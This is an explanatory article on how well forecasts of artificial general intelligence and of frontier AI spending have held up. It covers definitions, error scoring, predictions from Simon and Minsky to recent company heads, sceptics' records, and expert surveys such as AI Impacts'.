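# Forecasts of general AI by the 2030s and of the investment it would take: how reliable they have been

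## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Since the 1950s, people have tried to predict when it will arrive. Predictions now come from company heads, academic researchers, and amateur and professional forecasters. Some also include an estimate of how many billions of dollars the computers needed to train such a system would cost.

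The debate over these predictions involves two claims. The first is that general AI will arrive by the 2030s. Company heads tend to expect it sooner, usually saying it is two to five years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The second claim, made by sceptics, is that nobody can rely on public forecasts of investment in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day and the computers they depend on.

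Many forecasts tie the date of AGI to the money spent on it. Companies buy chips and use them for the computation that produces more capable models, and at some level of capability people will agree to call a model AGI. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to part of the step from computation to capability. These forecasts involve three questions, which are when AGI comes, how much companies spend, and what they get for the money. Suppose a forecaster says that companies will spend $1 trillion in 2030 and get AGI for it. Companies may spend that much in 2030 and get something well short of AGI. Or they may get AGI in 2030 for $100 billion, in which case the date was right and the spending forecast was ten times too high. A bad record on spending is therefore weak evidence about a forecaster's dates, unless the forecaster derived the dates from the spending.

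### How the definition moves the date

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey from April and May 2026, uses one of the more demanding definitions. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Respondents forecast whether and when more than half of the institute's panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting current events, gave 2047.

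The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives at all, which they gave an 80% chance. Their answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the year in which it becomes more likely than not falls later. They put their 75% point, on the same assumption, at 2065, and a straight line between the two points gives an even chance around 2057. This estimate is rough, because medians across a panel do not multiply exactly, but a headline of "experts say 2050" is still several years too early. The results also describe the target inconsistently. A footnote defines it as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

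The target called "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, is far lower. Its early wording survives in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, from a time when the question still had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test (hold a typed conversation that judges take for a human's) of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize;
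- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

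The question's author wrote that a typical college-educated person could easily do everything on the list. None of these tasks amounts to doing a job. In the second half of 2026, the middle forecast for weakly general AI was September 2027.

Metaculus has a stricter question about "general AI", whose middle forecast at the same time was November 2030. It also has four conditions, including robotics. 80,000 Hours objects that this definition is both too strict and too loose. A model could automate most remote work and still fail because robots lag behind. It could also pass without being able to work on a long project unaided or have a new scientific idea.

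Differing definitions do not account for all of the 23 years between the September 2027 and 2050 forecasts, because different people made them. Forecasters also disagree when they use the same definition. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters using Metaculus's definition of general AI gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by the late 2040s. A year later, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a closer interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030 on the same definition. Part of that difference may be due to timing, since ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts.

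A single survey that asks the question in two ways can isolate the effect of wording, and the research group AI Impacts has run several. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. The answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and that they could fully automate every occupation by 2116. In the next round, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 researchers' answers from December 2024, and the two dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

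It is hard to believe that machines would take 56 years to go from doing every task to doing every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Some respondents may have been thinking of jobs that people will want a human to do, such as priest, which might explain a modest delay. The researchers who ran the survey are unsure what causes the gap. The safer reading is that wording alone can shift a survey date by decades, and that both dates are uncertain by at least that much. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* presents evidence that writers have quoted the earlier task date far more widely than the occupation date.

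Even specialists mix up the labels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction. It uses "high-level machine intelligence" in one place for machines that beat people at every task, and in another for systems that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The report gives the 2047 date for both, although the two standards are very different.

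More usefully, they separate three events: a capability exists somewhere, people use it in ordinary products and workflows, and its effects become measurable in the economy or in security. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than wiring, so the lag for AI may be much shorter. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts capability and use separately. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will actually do half of them less than ten years after it becomes able to.

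Forecasts for narrower targets give even earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A system could meet that definition but not the Forecasting Research Institute's, which covers every desk occupation and caps the price. Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI exists. Their definition was a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at least as well as a well-trained person. The percentage is imprecise because the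 sample is small, but it shows that some researchers use "AGI" to describe current systems.

### Four kinds of investment figure

Published figures for AI investment measure at least four different things, and the amounts can be far apart. For example, a hypothetical company builds a cluster (a set of chips wired together to work on one job) for $12 billion, expects to use it for four years, and spends three months of that time training one model.

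| Measure | What it counts | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one training run | The use of the chips for the computation that produces one model | $0.75 billion |
| Cost of building a cluster | The chips, networking and building, whatever they later run | $12 billion |
| Yearly capital expenditure (capex) | Everything long-lived the company buys that year, AI or not | $30 billion |
| Multi-year commitment | What the company has announced or contracted to spend, here over five years | $100 billion |

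The training run comes to $0.75 billion because three months is one sixteenth of four years. Electricity and salaries would add to that, as would the experiments before the run, which only some published estimates include. The capex figure includes $18 billion for other data centres and, if the company is also a retailer, for warehouses. All four figures describe the same company in the same year, and the largest is 133 times the smallest.

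A forecast of one measure therefore cannot be checked against an outcome in another. If somebody predicted a $10 billion training run and the company in the table then announced its $100 billion plan, the forecaster could claim the prediction was too low, even though the actual run cost less than $1 billion. Commitments are also uncertain, because the company has not yet paid the money and may extend the schedule, renegotiate or cancel.

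Adding up investment figures can also lead to double-counting. Suppose an AI developer signs a contract to rent computers from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys the chips to fulfil it. A total for "AI investment" that includes both the developer's commitment and the cloud company's capex counts those chips twice.

One measure can sometimes set a limit on another. For example, a cluster that a company bought outright over two years cannot have cost more than the company's total capital spending in those years. This limit rules out some very high forecasts, but it cannot confirm any particular figure below it. It also doesn't apply if the company leased the machines, because the purchase then appears in another firm's accounts.

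### Scoring a forecast

Once forecast and outcome measure the same thing, the simplest score is the outcome divided by the forecast. Suppose someone predicted in 2022 that an industry would spend $100 billion in 2026, and it spent $200 billion. The ratio is 2. The same error in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio:

error = log₁₀(200 / 100) ≈ 0.3 OOM

A positive error means that the forecast was too low. If the industry had spent $50 billion, the ratio would be 0.5 and the error −0.3. The logarithm treats a doubling and a halving as equally large mistakes, whereas percentages put the first outcome 100% above the forecast and the second only 50% below it. Errors of +0.3 and −0.3 also average to zero, but the corresponding ratios of 2 and 0.5 average to 1.25, which looks like a tendency to forecast too low. The size of the errors without their signs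 still matters, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel and make a forecaster appear perfect.

Whether 0.3 OOM, about a factor of two, is a large error depends on how fast the quantity grows. A spending forecast that is too low by half is one year behind if spending doubles every year, but nearly four years behind if spending grows by 20% a year. The same error is also a smaller failure in a forecast made four years ahead than in one made a year ahead.

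Good forecasters also give a range, such as a 90% interval, which they expect to hold the outcome nine times in ten. If the 2022 forecast came with a 90% interval of $60 billion to $180 billion, then $200 billion fell outside it. One miss proves little, since one in ten is expected, but four misses in ten would count heavily against the forecaster. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, and such a forecaster would have only about a 1 in 80 chance of missing four or more times in ten if the outcomes were independent. AI forecasts often fail together, though, because a single surprise, such as a sudden rush of demand for chips, can make every spending forecast from the year before wrong. The width of the interval also matters, because a range of $1 billion to $10 trillion will hold almost any outcome but is too wide to help anyone plan.

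Metaculus prints a range of September 2026 to November 2029 beside its forecast for weakly general AI. The quartiles on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) show that such a range runs from the 25% point to the 75% point. It is therefore narrower than the full range of dates users expect, and if the forecasts are well calibrated, half of all outcomes will fall outside ranges like this.

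The error in a forecast date is naturally measured in years, or as the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted one, but neither can be calculated until the event happens. Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2050, and the absence of AGI today does not count against it. Forecasts that spread probability over many years do become partly testable as the years pass. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. If 2027 ends without it, that will count much less against him than against someone who had said 90%, since he thought that outcome three times as likely as the alternative. The score has to apply to the forecast as it stood on a given day, because a forecaster who could revise without limit and be judged only on the last version would always look accurate in the end. In February 2026, Metaculus's middle date for general AI was April 2033, according to a copy that the reference site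 Longterm Wiki keeps, and within months it moved more than two years earlier.

The remaining option is to score predictions that fall due along the way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for one in the survey that produced the 2050 date. It concerned a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software task a model can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the best figure by the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median was already too low, since later models could only raise the year's best figure.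 The result was 0.91 times the experts' median with more than seven months left, so a further improvement of 10% would make that median too low as well.

How much such a result bears on the AGI date is a matter of judgement. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration, and that skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event. The result is evidence about the AGI date only if the forecaster's own argument connects the two. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 because task lengths keep doubling should choose a later date if the doubling slows. If they would keep the date whatever METR measured, a correct prediction about task lengths is no evidence for that date.

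## Dates given by researchers and company heads since 1957

### Predictions from 1957 to 1970

The best-known early deadlines in AI come from an after-dinner speech. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, spoke to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the text with the computer scientist Allen Newell, and a journal printed it the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Its four predictions, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints, were that within ten years:

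- a computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
- "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of qualitative statements.

The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. For the theorem, the usual candidate is the Robbins conjecture in Boolean algebra, which William McCune's program proved in October 1996 after eight days of computing. *breakthrough in AI*, a mailing-list post that relays the New York Times report, places the problem on the fringe between mathematics and logic, so it might not count as important by a strict standard. The music prediction has no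 comparably clear date. A computer in Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon told his audience that a competent judge had found the results aesthetically interesting. The psychology prediction has not come true, since most psychological theories are still not programs.

Chess and the theorem both took about 40 years, four times as long as predicted. In Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), an email exchange, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was right about what computers would eventually do at chess, but his date was about 30 years too early.

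None of the four predictions was about general AI. Simon did say in the same speech that machines would handle the full range of problems people work on, but he gave no deadline beyond a "visible future". He later wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite this to his 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985.

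Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this prediction, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. I don't think this context makes Simon's prediction look much better.

In economics, comparative advantage is what each party does relatively best, and people can have it even when machines are better at everything. So Simon could believe without contradiction that machines would be able to do all work and that people would still do some of it. His forecast about jobs was milder than the famous sentence, but he did forecast that machines would be able to do all work, and that forecast failed.

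The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, at a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. By 1970 his date was about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His predicted wait went from 20 years to 16 and then to 24. All three dates were wrong, and nobody can check the cost estimate until such a machine exists.

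The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot in California, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied it at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Muehlhauser notes that Minsky's memory of what he believed in 1970 may not be reliable either.

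Minsky's published work is a fairer basis for judging him. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast expired in the 1990s. He had changed his mind well before then. American Heritage quotes him in 1982 calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

### What studies of old predictions found

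In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years after the date it was made. Experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and also resembled predictions that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues describe this pattern as "moving horizon" bias, a tendency to predict that AGI is the same number of years away no matter when the prediction is made. They caution that the dataset is limited.

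AI Impacts later edited the same collection and did find that people who worked specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts in the edited version by where they came from. Only 5 were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 came from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Together, these three groups make up about 70% of the data. One of those futurists co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose contractors assembled the collection, and most of the interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. If experts and non-experts in this collection agree, it may be because many of them read the same things.

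Recent forecasts also fit poorly with the pattern of general AI staying 15 to 25 years away. Company heads now say it is two to five years away. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the predicted wait until machines could beat people at every task fell from 38 years in the 2022 round to 24 in 2023 and about 18 in 2024.

Muehlhauser mainly asked whether people had over-hyped AI throughout its history. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The collection has only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. In all three, they extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the human brain's.

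The second AI boom, in the 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, because they feared that inflated expectations would end in a collapse. The expectations that failed when the boom ended were about products, so their failure is weak evidence about the reliability of AGI forecasts.

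Even in the first period, some researchers disagreed with the optimists. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered bets on what computers would do, and John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait to collect. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years, which was correct on most definitions of the term.

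Muehlhauser says his search was not systematic, and he came across several forecasts that the collection lacks, so there may have been more forecasts in the quiet decades than it shows. Still, a few founders of the field made failed predictions in its first 15 years, and most of their successors were more careful, so the popular story that experts have been promising AGI in 20 years ever since the 1950s is wrong.

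### Recent predictions that have fallen due

In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The LessWrong blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year, rated this "mostly false", but added that the question is hard to settle because current systems are far better than people at some things and worse at others. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence might come that year and would come by the end of 2026 "for sure". He defined superintelligence as being smarter than any human at anything, which is a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

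Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower prediction in March 2025. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and said it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Judging this prediction depends on whose code is counted and how. A script can produce thousands of worthless lines, so jessicata prefers to count code that programmers have merged into a company's products, and judges that AI's share of it at large technology companies was below 90% in September 2025. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis from late 2025 by an AI safety organisation, also concludes that the prediction failed. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that AI wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Amodei was therefore wrong about the date, even at his own company,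 but by far less than Simon's 30 years.

Even if the prediction had come true, that would have been little evidence about AGI. In 2025 Anthropic's employees estimated that its Claude model made them 20–40% faster, when it was probably already writing most of their committed code. Writing code is only part of a programmer's work, and people still had to decide what to build and check the result.

Mistakes like Musk's and Amodei's are common. Of the 11 predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, one was correct, one was partly correct, and nine were false or mostly false. Eight of the nine overestimated what AI would do. One forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, by the end of the year, but the best score was about 37%. Another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. None did, though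 the mistake was smaller than if the forecaster had been confident.

This is a convenience sample, and jessicata points out that people who expect a lot of AI in the near term are more likely to make notable predictions about it. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an unsigned list of 44 failures, has a worse selection problem. It leaves out every prediction that came true, so it can't show what share of anyone's predictions failed. Six of the failures are Musk's, including his prediction of a million robotaxis by 2020.

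OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met this goal. It used the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, so its announcement is weaker evidence than a result from an outside tester. Its target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028.

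### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in all the ways a remote worker does, and work unaided on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Amodei has called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

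Redwood Research turned this into something that people could check. On its reading, powerful AI could do three things:

- run AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as the work would go with human labour;
- do virtually all the remote scientific research of any given company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields;
- automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though perhaps not all of them at once, because there may be too few chips.

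Redwood says the forecast will have failed if AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood's analyst put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

The definition is open to dispute. One commenter on jessicata's list noted that discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize take years, while Anthropic promised only a system that could do tasks lasting up to a few weeks. On that reading, a system that did a laureate's work for a week at a time could meet the definition without making any great discovery. Redwood's conditions are stricter, because automating a company's research includes automating its long projects.

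Redwood based its low estimate mainly on METR's measurements of task length. Extending the trend to the end of 2026, Redwood projected that AI would complete tasks that take a person about 16 hours with a 50% success rate, and 3-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. To see what Anthropic's date would require, it compressed the path in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, to 60% of its length. On that path, by September 2026 AI would complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months, and by December it would have fully automated research engineering. Redwood thought that only a breakthrough could close the gap between the trend and this path, and that breakthroughs large enough to do so come roughly once a decade.

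Progress has since been faster than Redwood's trend line. The Mythos preview passed the 3-hour mark in May 2026, nearly eight months ahead of the trend, which is a reason to give Anthropic's forecast somewhat better odds than the same method gave in 2025. But progress is still far short of what Anthropic's date requires. OpenAI's research intern does tasks of a few days under supervision in the month when the compressed path has AI doing months of work.

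Anthropic never gave a probability, and its language ranged from "we expect" to "could". Redwood assumed that it meant about 50%. On that assumption, the two possible outcomes would be very unequal as evidence:

powerful AI arrives: 0.50 / 0.06 ≈ 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favour

it does not arrive: 0.94 / 0.50 ≈ 1.9 to 1 in Redwood's favour

If Anthropic's forecast fails in July 2027, that would therefore count only mildly against its judgement, but if the forecast comes true, Redwood would be seriously embarrassed. Anthropic could have made its forecast easier to test by naming milestones, and Redwood complains that it knows of none apart from the claims about code.

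Other well-known forecasts made in 2025 fall due later in the decade. The following come from jessicata's collection.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 50% chance of AGI within three years | 2028 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AGI "will probably get developed" in the current US presidential term | January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AI that can invent hypotheses on the level of relativity, probably three to five years away | 2030 |

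Hassabis's forecast is the most demanding of these and the clearest about what would count as AGI. Legg's can't be proved wrong outright, because he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by his date.

### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have also made testable predictions. A forum post from April 2025 predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. One of its main arguments was that AI models did badly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. The post listed seven models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, that scored 0%, and noted that even the best models scored below 5%. Its author concluded that talk of exponential progress came from measuring the wrong things.

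The scores rose within a year of the post. In February 2026, Google reported a verified 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 for its Gemini 3.1 Pro model. The post's author had mistaken early scores for a trend. One commenter had warned at the time that the designers of such a test pick tasks that current models fail, so low scores in the first weeks show only that the designers succeeded in finding such tasks.

That undermines the argument without refuting the conclusion. The author had said from the start that the puzzles were a low bar and that even a system scoring 100% would not be an AGI. They had also said that several years without a high score would point to slow progress, and by the same reasoning a high score within a year points to fast progress. The post also makes arguments that do not depend on the puzzles, including that AI has had no clear effect on productivity, that robotics is progressing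 slowly, and that the author believes AGI needs scientific breakthroughs that nobody has made yet. Each of these needs its own evidence, and the prediction cannot be proved wrong before 2030.

Other sceptics have had mixed results. The psychologist Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and jessicata graded this correct. One commenter replied that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could probably do another of the tasks, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. In 2023 jessicata wrongly guessed that AI would still be unable to solve a certain word puzzle, or one much like it, in 2025.

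Muehlhauser considers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was right that the methods of the 1960s would not lead to general intelligence, but Keenable lists him among the failures because he was too pessimistic about what they could do at chess. The forum post's conclusion may likewise hold even if its best-known example proves wrong.

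### How much past failures prove

The failed predictions are not evidence that AGI is far away. Every forecast for 1978, 1985 or 1994 is wrong whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2130, so these failures can't help anyone choose between the two later dates.

These forecasts help show how far to trust confident insiders. Conversable Economist concludes from Simon's 1957 speech, roughly, that the people with the most expertise and imagination may be so excited by a field's advances that they understate its difficulties. Simon could point to real successes, including a program that found proofs of theorems and another that played a fair game of checkers, but he wrongly assumed that progress on such problems would carry over to the rest. Many of his colleagues believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue won at chess and could do very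 little else.

A forecast based on one narrow measure, such as the share of code that AI writes, has the same weakness. The breadth of current systems is a better basis, because a single model can now write software, answer medical questions and hold a conversation, which no program could do in 1957. Breadth can still mislead if all the tasks share a feature that makes them easy for a machine, such as being short.

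A crude correction is to stretch the optimists' dates by the size of past errors. Simon's chess and theorem predictions took four times as long to come true as he said. Company heads now give two to five years, and multiplying by four makes that 8 to 20 years, or roughly 2034 to 2046. Even these dates may be too early, because the factor of four comes only from predictions that eventually came true. Good's 1962 forecast gave 16 years, and after 64 years it still hasn't come true. The sample is far too small to support a real estimate, but it shows that someone can take the historical record seriously and still expect AGI within a few decades.

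### Spending as a sign of conviction

One reply to this history is that forecasters now have money at stake, whereas Simon and Good risked only their reputations. Sarma and colleagues treat large technology companies' investment as an implicit forecast. They estimate that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. They compare this with Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom, which received roughly $500 million over a decade to write down common-sense knowledge for computers.

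Cyc is a poor comparison because it was one project, while the $300 billion comes from four of the world's largest companies. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes puts the whole AI industry of 1988 at "billions of dollars". If that means about $3 billion, spending has grown by a factor of 100, compared with 600 when measured from Cyc. Inflation accounts for part of the growth, but the increase is still very large. However, investors in the 1980s were paying for expert systems and didn't need AGI to make a profit. Today's investors may not need it either, if enough customers pay for AI that falls short of it.

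A company may also spend heavily on something it considers unlikely. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that a rival will build AGI by 2030, and expects to lose $2 trillion in value if it has nothing to match. It could reasonably spend up to $200 billion to prevent that loss. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about competition, and add that these companies have few comparably attractive ways to invest so much money. An outsider who knows only that the company spent $200 billion can't tell whether it puts the probability at 10% or 90%.

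The most serious objection is that the forecasts and the investment are not independent evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms with the boldest forecasts are often also the largest investors. A bold forecast helps a company raise money, and people then cite the money as evidence for the forecast.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk gave the boldest dates described here, but the spending figure covers Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The AI developers also rent computers from the cloud companies. When a cloud company builds a data centre to fill a developer's order, it is mainly betting that the developer can pay, and it may not share the developer's belief about AGI.

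Circularity means that the spending adds little to whatever reasons the forecasters already had, though the forecasts could still be right. Spending would be stronger evidence if it came from investors who had reached their own view of the date and stood to lose the money if AGI arrived late. A lender who could be repaid only from revenue that AGI brought in by 2030 would be making that kind of bet.

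## Expert surveys, forecasting platforms and tournaments

Surveys, prediction websites and forecasting tournaments mostly collect dates for general AI from people who aren't raising money for an AI company, so their answers avoid some of the circularity in company forecasts. AI Impacts surveys published researchers, the Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and Metaculus combines forecasts that users can change at any time.

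### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

In September 2026 AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey, using answers it had collected in December 2024. Portfolio reports that the project emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. The project received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

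AI Impacts pays respondents and keeps its invitation vague to avoid hearing only from people with strong views, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. The sample may still be biased. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues the survey recruits from, and if they share their employers' views, the survey's dates are too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did expected human-level AI earlier than other respondents. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early.

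AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which a milestone has a given probability of being feasible, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks others for the probability that it will be feasible by given years. Each person's answers form three pairs of a year and a probability. The project fits a continuous curve to each person's pairs and combines the curves, and the headline date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. AI Impacts acknowledges that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement. The choice of curve matters most for dates far from the years that people gave.

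Researchers sometimes give different forecasts when asked for a year than when asked for a probability, though the two formats should produce the same answer. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) gives an example from the 2016 round, in a question about classifying images. Researchers asked for the year with a 50% chance said 2020, while researchers asked for the chance by 2026 said 50%.

### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

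A much larger inconsistency is the gap between the dates for every task and for every occupation. Different respondents get the two questions, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, and these are the years in which each reached a 50% chance:

| Answers from | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
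| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 task date. Because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, the gap between answers to the different questions can't be due to different kinds of people answering each one. A bigger sample can't remove the gap either. Surveying 2,778 people instead of 352 makes each group's median more precise, but it doesn't correct the error if the wording pushes everyone in a group the same way.

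Alexander thinks most respondents had no settled view and produced one on the spot. Many had built a computer vision program or helped a robot arm assemble cars, and may never have thought about when machines would do everything. The order of the questions may also matter, because the occupations question comes after questions about particular jobs. Someone who has just thought about how hard it would be to automate a surgeon's work may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

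The 2023 answers contain an even plainer contradiction. Respondents gave a 25% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply by the early 2030s. 80,000 Hours points out that their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job, the one they know best, was 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043. A machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so the estimate for AI research should be at least as high as the estimate for every task.

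Changes between rounds are also hard to interpret, even though AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. From 2016 to 2022, the task date moved about a year earlier while the occupation date moved 26 years later, so the change in one was a poor guide to the change in the other. Both dates have moved earlier in every round since 2022, so it is reasonable to conclude that researchers now expect human-level AI sooner. How much sooner is unclear, because between 2022 and 2023 the task date moved 13 years earlier and the occupation date 48 years earlier. AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

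An older survey makes the recent shift look less dramatic. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), first reported in 2014, found a median of 2040 to 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, and 2075 for a nine in ten chance. It polled different people and used a different definition, so the comparison is loose, but AI Impacts' task dates from 2016 and 2022 were later than 2050, and those from 2023 and 2024 fall between 2040 and 2050.

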